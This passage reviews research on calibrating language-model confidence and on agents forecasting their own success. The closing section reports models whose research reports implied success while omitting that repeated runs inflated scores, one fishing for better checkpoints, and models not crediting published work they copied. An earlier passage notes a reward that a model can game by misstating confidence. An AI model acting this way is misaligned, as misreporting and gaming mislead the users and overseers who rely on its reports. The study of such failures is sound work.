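DCPO's confidence reward is also flawed because, as Tan and colleagues point out, it isn't a proper scoring rule. A model can reduce its average penalty by misstating its confidence. The target for each response is halfway between its correctness (1 or 0) and its group's success rate, and the penalty is the absolute distance from that target. If two of eight answers are right, the targets are 0.625 for the right answers and 0.125 for the wrong ones. A model that can't tell which are which has an average penalty of 0.19 if it states the actual success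 rate, 0.25, but only 0.125 if it states 0.125. DCPO had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR in Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests (0.128 against 0.139), but a higher one in Fan and colleagues' tests (0.217 against 0.159 in mathematics and 0.153 against 0.075 in programming).

### Why models repeat a few confidence figures

Even with a good reward, a model may use only a few confidence levels. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers also came with high confidence.

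Reinforcement learning struggles to teach a model to use confidence figures it rarely states, because those figures seldom appear in the samples it learns from. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each figure shrinks in proportion to the figure's probability. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't improve, because the model mostly moved between a few common figures. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the difficult MinervaMath problems than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

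Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. The original model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each response receives a confidence target halfway between its correctness and the question's success rate. On a question with a 20% success rate, a right answer gets 0.6 and a wrong one 0.1.
3. The researchers select responses so that every target is equally common. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
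4. The model learns to reproduce the confidence targets for all the selected responses, but learns the reasoning and answers only from those that were right.

Starting RLCR from this model lowered its ECE on eight mathematics sets from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%.

Fan and colleagues avoid written figures altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculates

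confidence = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)]

from the probabilities the model gives them. The result can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to sample a better figure. This gives a user much finer control over which answers to accept. In programming, CREDO offered 932 possible cut-off points and DCPO only 10, and DCPO's highest figure covered half of all answers.

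Fan and colleagues improved a model's confidence estimates without retraining it. They averaged all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the one figure it wrote. For a model trained only on correctness, this raised the AUROC in mathematics from 0.78 to 0.86. The probabilities evidently contained some information about the model's errors that the written figure left out.

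Yu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with RLCR gave different confidence figures in responses that reached the same answer. Their method instead measures confidence by the agreement between samples. Besides rewarding correctness, it rewards right answers for agreeing with other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. Its ECE averaged 0.108 across HotpotQA and three other datasets, compared with 0.163 for RLCR's stated confidence. The drawback is that the model has to answer each question several times.

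### Confidence on unfamiliar subjects

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy on the questions used in training, and it can't promise more than that. RLCR training maximises

Σ_x μ(x)[p(x)² − (q(x) − p(x))²]

where μ(x) is the share of training devoted to question x, p(x) is the chance that the model's answer is right, and q(x) is its stated confidence. As with a critic's values for unvisited states, the confidence figure for a question that never appears has no effect on the total.

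Suppose a model learns from arithmetic questions to state a confidence of 0.8 after neat working, and is right 80% of the time. On chemistry questions, equally neat working leads to the right answer only 30% of the time. Stating 0.8 there would earn an average of 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16, while stating 0.3 would earn 0.09. But if training included no chemistry, the model never received that lower reward.

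How well confidence carries over therefore has to be tested by experiment. Finlay and colleagues tried to improve this transfer with CALIBER, which asks the model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the question, and the target is the success rate of the whole group of answers. After answering, it estimates whether this particular answer is right, and the target is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The table gives the ECE of the final estimate, along with results for RLCR and CalibSFT.

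| Model and training questions | Test questions | Correctness reward | RLCR | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA (familiar) | 0.37 | 0.03 | – |
| The same model | TriviaQA, SimpleQA, MATH-500, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, GPQA | 0.46 | 0.21 | – |
| 7-billion-parameter model, Big-Math | Big-Math (familiar) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 (CALIBER) |
| The same model | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.09 (CALIBER) |
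| The same model | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 (CALIBER) |
| The same model | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.30 (CALIBER) |
| Qwen3-8B, DeepScaleR | Eight mathematics sets (familiar) | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.09 (CalibSFT, then RLCR) |
| The same model | HotpotQA, MuSiQue, TriviaQA, NQ-Open, PopQA, WebQuestions, DROP, LiveBench Reasoning | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.18 (CalibSFT, then RLCR) |

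RLCR produced better calibration than correctness training on every unfamiliar test in the table, so some of what it teaches carries over. But its calibration errors were larger on these tests than on familiar questions, and seven times as large for the model trained on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are often still high. They also found that when the model gave several incompatible answers to one unfamiliar question, its confidence figures often added up to more than 100%.

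Accuracy on unfamiliar subjects can fall too. Finlay and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model scored 59.9% on GPQA after correctness training and 42.8% after RLCR, although the 7-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy. When Damani and colleagues added a short fine-tuning stage before RLCR in mathematics, ECE on five unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%. CalibSFT raised accuracy on its eight unfamiliar datasets from 44.0% to 45.7%.

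Finlay and colleagues also swapped CALIBER's two targets, so that the model learned its final estimate from the group's success rate. On familiar mathematics, the swap slightly improved the smaller model's ECE (0.024 against 0.028). On all three unfamiliar tests, both models did worse, and the larger model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.025 to 0.143. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the early estimate helps the model learn which kinds of question it can solve, but they haven't tested this directly.

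On GPQA, the smaller CALIBER model had a low ECE but an AUROC of only 0.585. Its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by always giving its overall accuracy, 38.2%, as its confidence. The larger model did much better, with an AUROC of 0.731 and a Brier score of 0.205, compared with 0.244 for a constant forecast.

SimpleQA remained difficult for every method. The smaller CALIBER model answered only 5% of its questions correctly but stated an average confidence of up to 35%. Its Brier score was 0.163, worse than the 0.048 that a constant forecast of 5% would have scored. Its confidence still helped somewhat to rank the answers, with an AUROC of 0.669.

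## How well language-model agents forecast their own success

A SimpleQA question needs one answer, so the model states its confidence once. A language-model agent may take dozens of steps, such as reading files, editing code and running commands, before anyone can check the result. A forecast before the work could help a user decide whether to start the agent. A forecast during the work could show when to stop it, and one afterwards could show whether a person needs to check the result.

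### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues collected forecasts at all three points for *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). They picked 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, this second agent could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. Afterwards, it also saw the proposed change. In another version, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

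| Model (success rate) | Time of forecast | Mean forecast | AUROC (95% interval) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.51 |
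| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.36 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) | 0.26 |

The forecasts made after the work were between 34 and 55 percentage points too high on average. A constant forecast equal to each model's success rate would have had a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Every forecast in the table did worse.

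The forecasts also ranked the attempts poorly. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, even though seeing the finished work should make a forecast easier. The intervals overlap heavily, so this difference could be luck. For GPT and Claude, the intervals for the ordinary review also include 0.5, so their reviews may have been no better than chance at telling successes from failures.

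Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task is. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a browser. Before the work, the forecast was a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the browser engine's exact name for the setting. After seeing tidy code, the reviewer raised the forecast to 82%, but the change failed.

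Before starting work, the three models all predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right, so agreement between the models was not a sign of accuracy. The five value networks at the glass door also agreed with each other and were wrong.

The researchers asked for a forecast when 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps were complete. From the first stage to the last, the mean forecast fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. These declines would have been little help to a user deciding when to stop an attempt, because at each stage the average forecast for successful attempts was within 5 percentage points of the average for failed ones. Claude's forecasts even fell slightly more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

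A drop in an agent's average forecast can improve its calibration even if the forecasts get no better at separating successes from failures. GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.32 to 0.19 as its forecasts came closer to its success rate, but its AUROC stayed at about 0.53. Claude's average forecast dropped too far, ending 10 points below its success rate.

The three models were overconfident on these hard tasks, but the experiment doesn't show whether unfamiliarity was the cause. Nobody measured how closely the tasks resembled the models' training data or compared them with easier or more familiar tasks. Difficulty also depends on the model. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Claude Fable 5 was completing 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro tasks by mid-2026. An average forecast of 77% was 55 points too high for Gemini 3 Pro but would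 be slightly too low for a model with that success rate.

### What looking for bugs changes

The instruction to look for bugs lowered every model's average forecast and reduced its expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

A reviewer told to search for bugs might find real faults and lower its forecasts for the attempts that contain them, or it might just lower all its forecasts. For GPT, the evidence points to the second explanation, because its forecasts fell by about 11 points for successful attempts and 12 points for failed ones. Rescaling the ordinary forecasts to match the observed success rates gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, much better than the search for bugs achieved.

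The other two models may have found real faults. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points for failed attempts and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. With so few successes, neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), but one case shows how the instruction can help. A change that was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and forecast an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer had forecast 25% after noticing that a later function would drop the identifier from the output.

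Newer models still have trouble separating good work from bad. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review about 1,090 pieces of work each. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong work and rejected 7.8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% of the wrong work but rejected 58.4% of the correct work. For yes-or-no decisions, the AUROC is the average of the share of correct work accepted and the share of wrong work rejected, which gives 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for GPT-6 Astra. A user who switched from Opus 5.5 to GPT-6 Astra would get fewer bad changes but lose many more good ones, with no better judgement overall.

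### Learning from recent failures

A model might forecast its success better if it had the results of its recent attempts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this with a series of nine contracts. Each paid the model $1 for solving a programming task and charged it $1 for failing. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined the contract. If it accepted, it attempted the task and received the result before the next offer.

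With a chance p of success, accepting a contract earns an average of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

dollars, so a model that only wants to maximise its earnings should accept when p is above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn $0.50 per contract.

Over 512 series, GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts, kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its ranking of the tasks, measured by AUROC, was already somewhat better than chance and did not improve, but the model began to profit from that ranking once it declined the tasks it rated lowest.

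Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after the model had failed about half of a run of contracts. The models' decisions were reasonable given those forecasts, so Barkan and colleagues blame the poor results on overconfidence rather than bad decision-making. For most models, experience changed how many contracts they accepted much more than how well they could distinguish contracts they would complete from those they would fail.

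In a separate test on 1,140 single-step programming tasks, all the models overestimated their success rate before starting, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning in both experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

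In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-bench Pro, and gave a new forecast after every tool call, such as opening a file or running a test. Some were allowed to reason, but they did no better than the others. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly in attempts that succeeded, which at first improved their AUROC, but it then rose gradually in failing attempts too, and their AUROC ended lower than it started.

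In the later study by Kaddour and colleagues, which used different models, tasks and prompts, confidence fell during the work. The researchers told the model to look for signs of confusion in a partial record, which might lower any forecast. Whether confidence rises or falls during a task may therefore depend on the prompt, and neither change reliably shows how the attempt is going.

### Training each step's confidence on the final outcome

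Instead of changing the prompt, Hathidara trained an agent to forecast its own results. The method extends confidence rewards for single answers to tasks of many steps. After every action, the agent states its chance of eventually completing the task. GRPO already samples several attempts at each task, so every step can take its attempt's final outcome, Y = 1 or 0, as a label. The main reward for the stated confidence c is

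r = 1 − (c − Y)²

Suppose two of six attempts at a task succeed. At the first step, the attempts look alike, and the figure with the best average reward is the success rate, one in three. If the agent later finds itself in a position from which it almost always fails, a figure near 0 earns more. During live training, each step's advantage is

A = [Y − mean(Y)] + [r − mean(r)]

where both means cover the group of attempts. The first bracket encourages success and the second encourages accurate confidence. The formula leaves out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, which can itself cause overconfidence.

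Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct *offline*, on recorded attempts, in three text environments: household chores in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. The table gives the AUROC for predicting an attempt's outcome from the confidence at a single step. The "baseline" predictor used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column shows the result after Hathidara removed the part of the trained confidence that could be predicted from those two numbers.

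| Environment | Before training | After training | Baseline | After training, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training raised the AUROC in all three environments, and the 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as average. But the baseline, which never saw the agent's confidence, did better than the trained agent in ALFWorld and TextWorld. After adjustment, the trained agent's figures are still well above the untrained agent's, which range from 0.479 to 0.534. Training therefore taught the agent something beyond noticing that long attempts tend to fail, though less than the unadjusted figures suggest.

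On WebShop, six reward formulas gave similar AUROCs, between 0.82 and 0.88, even though at least one was not a proper scoring rule. The formulas may still differ in how well they train the agent to state accurate probabilities, which AUROC does not measure.

Hathidara then trained the agent *online*, as it attempted ALFWorld tasks, using four versions of the reward. Its ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while its success rate stayed at about 20%. Much of this improvement came from learning that failure was common. The untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%, although only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Training lowered that average to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

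The results are more convincing for the first three steps, where successful and failed attempts count equally. A constant forecast would score 0.161 on these steps. The untrained agent did worse, scoring 0.229, while the trained agents did better, scoring between 0.137 and 0.157, so the trained agents had learned more than just the average success rate.

One version of the reward also distorted the agent's stated confidence. It included a small bonus for estimates near 50%, to stop the agent from always answering 0 or 100%. With that bonus, an agent with a 6% chance of success earns the highest expected reward by stating about 19%. This may be why that version had an ECE of 0.115, while a version that instead rewarded differences between the estimates within a group had an ECE of 0.054.

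### Which tasks, or which attempts

Training mainly taught the agent to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. The untrained agent could already rank tasks fairly well after a step or two, but in one test where it always chose its most likely output, it gave itself exactly a 50% chance of success at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first-step forecasts had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.70, even though it had not yet received any response from the environment.

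It learned much less about individual attempts. Over the first three steps, the AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and no version improved it significantly. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both outcomes before and after training, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. In TextWorld, the same measure rose by 0.07 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.13), but there was no gain when it was calculated over the whole episode.

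Training raised the success rate among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence from 49% to 56–66%. But if a user attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the success rate was 36% with the untrained agent and 35–36% with the trained ones.

Hathidara trained the agent separately for each environment and tested it on new tasks from the same one. The results therefore don't show how accurately an agent that has learned which household chores it fails at would forecast its success at shopping.

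### GPT-5.1 on five benchmarks

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) measured the confidence of GPT-5.1, without further training, on five benchmarks: WebShop, ALFWorld, a set of simulated websites called REAL, and versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half the instructions left out a detail. Matsnev tested three prompts on each benchmark, with 100 tasks per combination. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every combination, and its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

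It could still rank attempts well on some benchmarks. With the simplest prompt, the AUROC of its final confidence figure was 0.86 on WebShop and 0.85 on ALFWorld, but only 0.42 on REAL, worse than chance. Rescaling the confidence figures could make them useful on the first two benchmarks, but would not help on REAL.

The number of steps was again a strong predictor of success. A whole attempt is commonly scored by the geometric mean of its confidence figures. On ALFWorld, this gave AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.96. Replacing the figures with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and dividing 1 by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. A score could therefore have a high AUROC without containing any information from the agent. On REAL, where the number of steps was a weak predictor, these substitutes barely worked.

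Sometimes an agent is likely to fail because the request is incomplete. If a user asks for a shirt and doesn't mention a size, the user can't tell what is missing from the agent's low confidence in its next click. Matsnev therefore told the agent to rate separately how much the request left open, and to ask a question when that rating reached 0.5. Across five models, this raised the F1 score for asking at the right times by about 0.28 compared with the simplest prompt. The extra instructions seem to have slightly lowered the average success rate, which fell from 28.6% to 27.0%.

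The tools an agent uses can also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents overconfident, while their confidence was closer to their accuracy when they used a code interpreter. A failed program returns an error message, but a misleading web page can look like a reliable one.

### Later models

Tests of models from the second half of 2026 show that confidence matches accuracy more closely in some models than in others. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 123 questions with an average confidence of 98.5% and got 82.9% right. Its confidence was always between 90% and 100%, which gave users little help in deciding which answers to check. Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels, averaging about 92% on the same kind of questions, and got 89% right.

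The test also included a version that buried the relevant evidence. There, Fable 5's accuracy fell to about 81% but its average confidence fell only to 88%, so the gap between them widened from about 2 points to 8. Burying the evidence makes a question harder to answer, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity either.

Agents' estimates were less accurate on longer tasks. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch and then estimate their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points. They often estimated about 80%, with little relation to their actual score on each program. Claude Opus 5 averaged 96.8% on such tasks, so it could not have overestimated its average score by more than 3.2 points. It is hard to test whether a model would recognise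 its failures when it scores this high.

The same models' estimates of their working time show that a nearly constant forecast can look accurate. Both tended to predict about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus 4.8's forecasts looked good because it took 85 minutes on average. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, and its forecasts were typically about four times too long.

An agent's forecasts can be poor without being overconfident. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent reviewed a data analysis and estimated how many of 100 reasonable reanalyses would reach a more positive conclusion. Most of its estimates were between 30 and 70. Even when the data contained a real effect, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the share of other analyses that reached a more positive conclusion.

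### Reports on a new research problem

None of these tests compares an agent's forecasts on familiar and unfamiliar tasks of equal difficulty. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, came closer by choosing a problem whose best known solution was published too late for the models to have learned from it. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with the published solution, which came from human researchers.

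GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Yet both models' reports implied success. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both reports described their methods in detail as if they were new and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

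These reports contained no probabilities, so nobody can calculate their calibration. They may not show that the models misjudged their own work, either. In their recorded reasoning, both models recognised that the repeats would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In each case, somebody has to check the work for the user. But if a model already has evidence that its result is weak and leaves it out of the report, better forecasting alone won't make the report reliable.

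Epoch AI also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training had probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based partly on the published one, which it didn't mention in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the published method but stopped after several poor results. Neither fully matched the human method, so the problem was hard even for models that had probably seen the solution. Unfamiliarity can therefore explain only part of the earlier models' failure. The newer models also overstated the novelty of their work in their reports.
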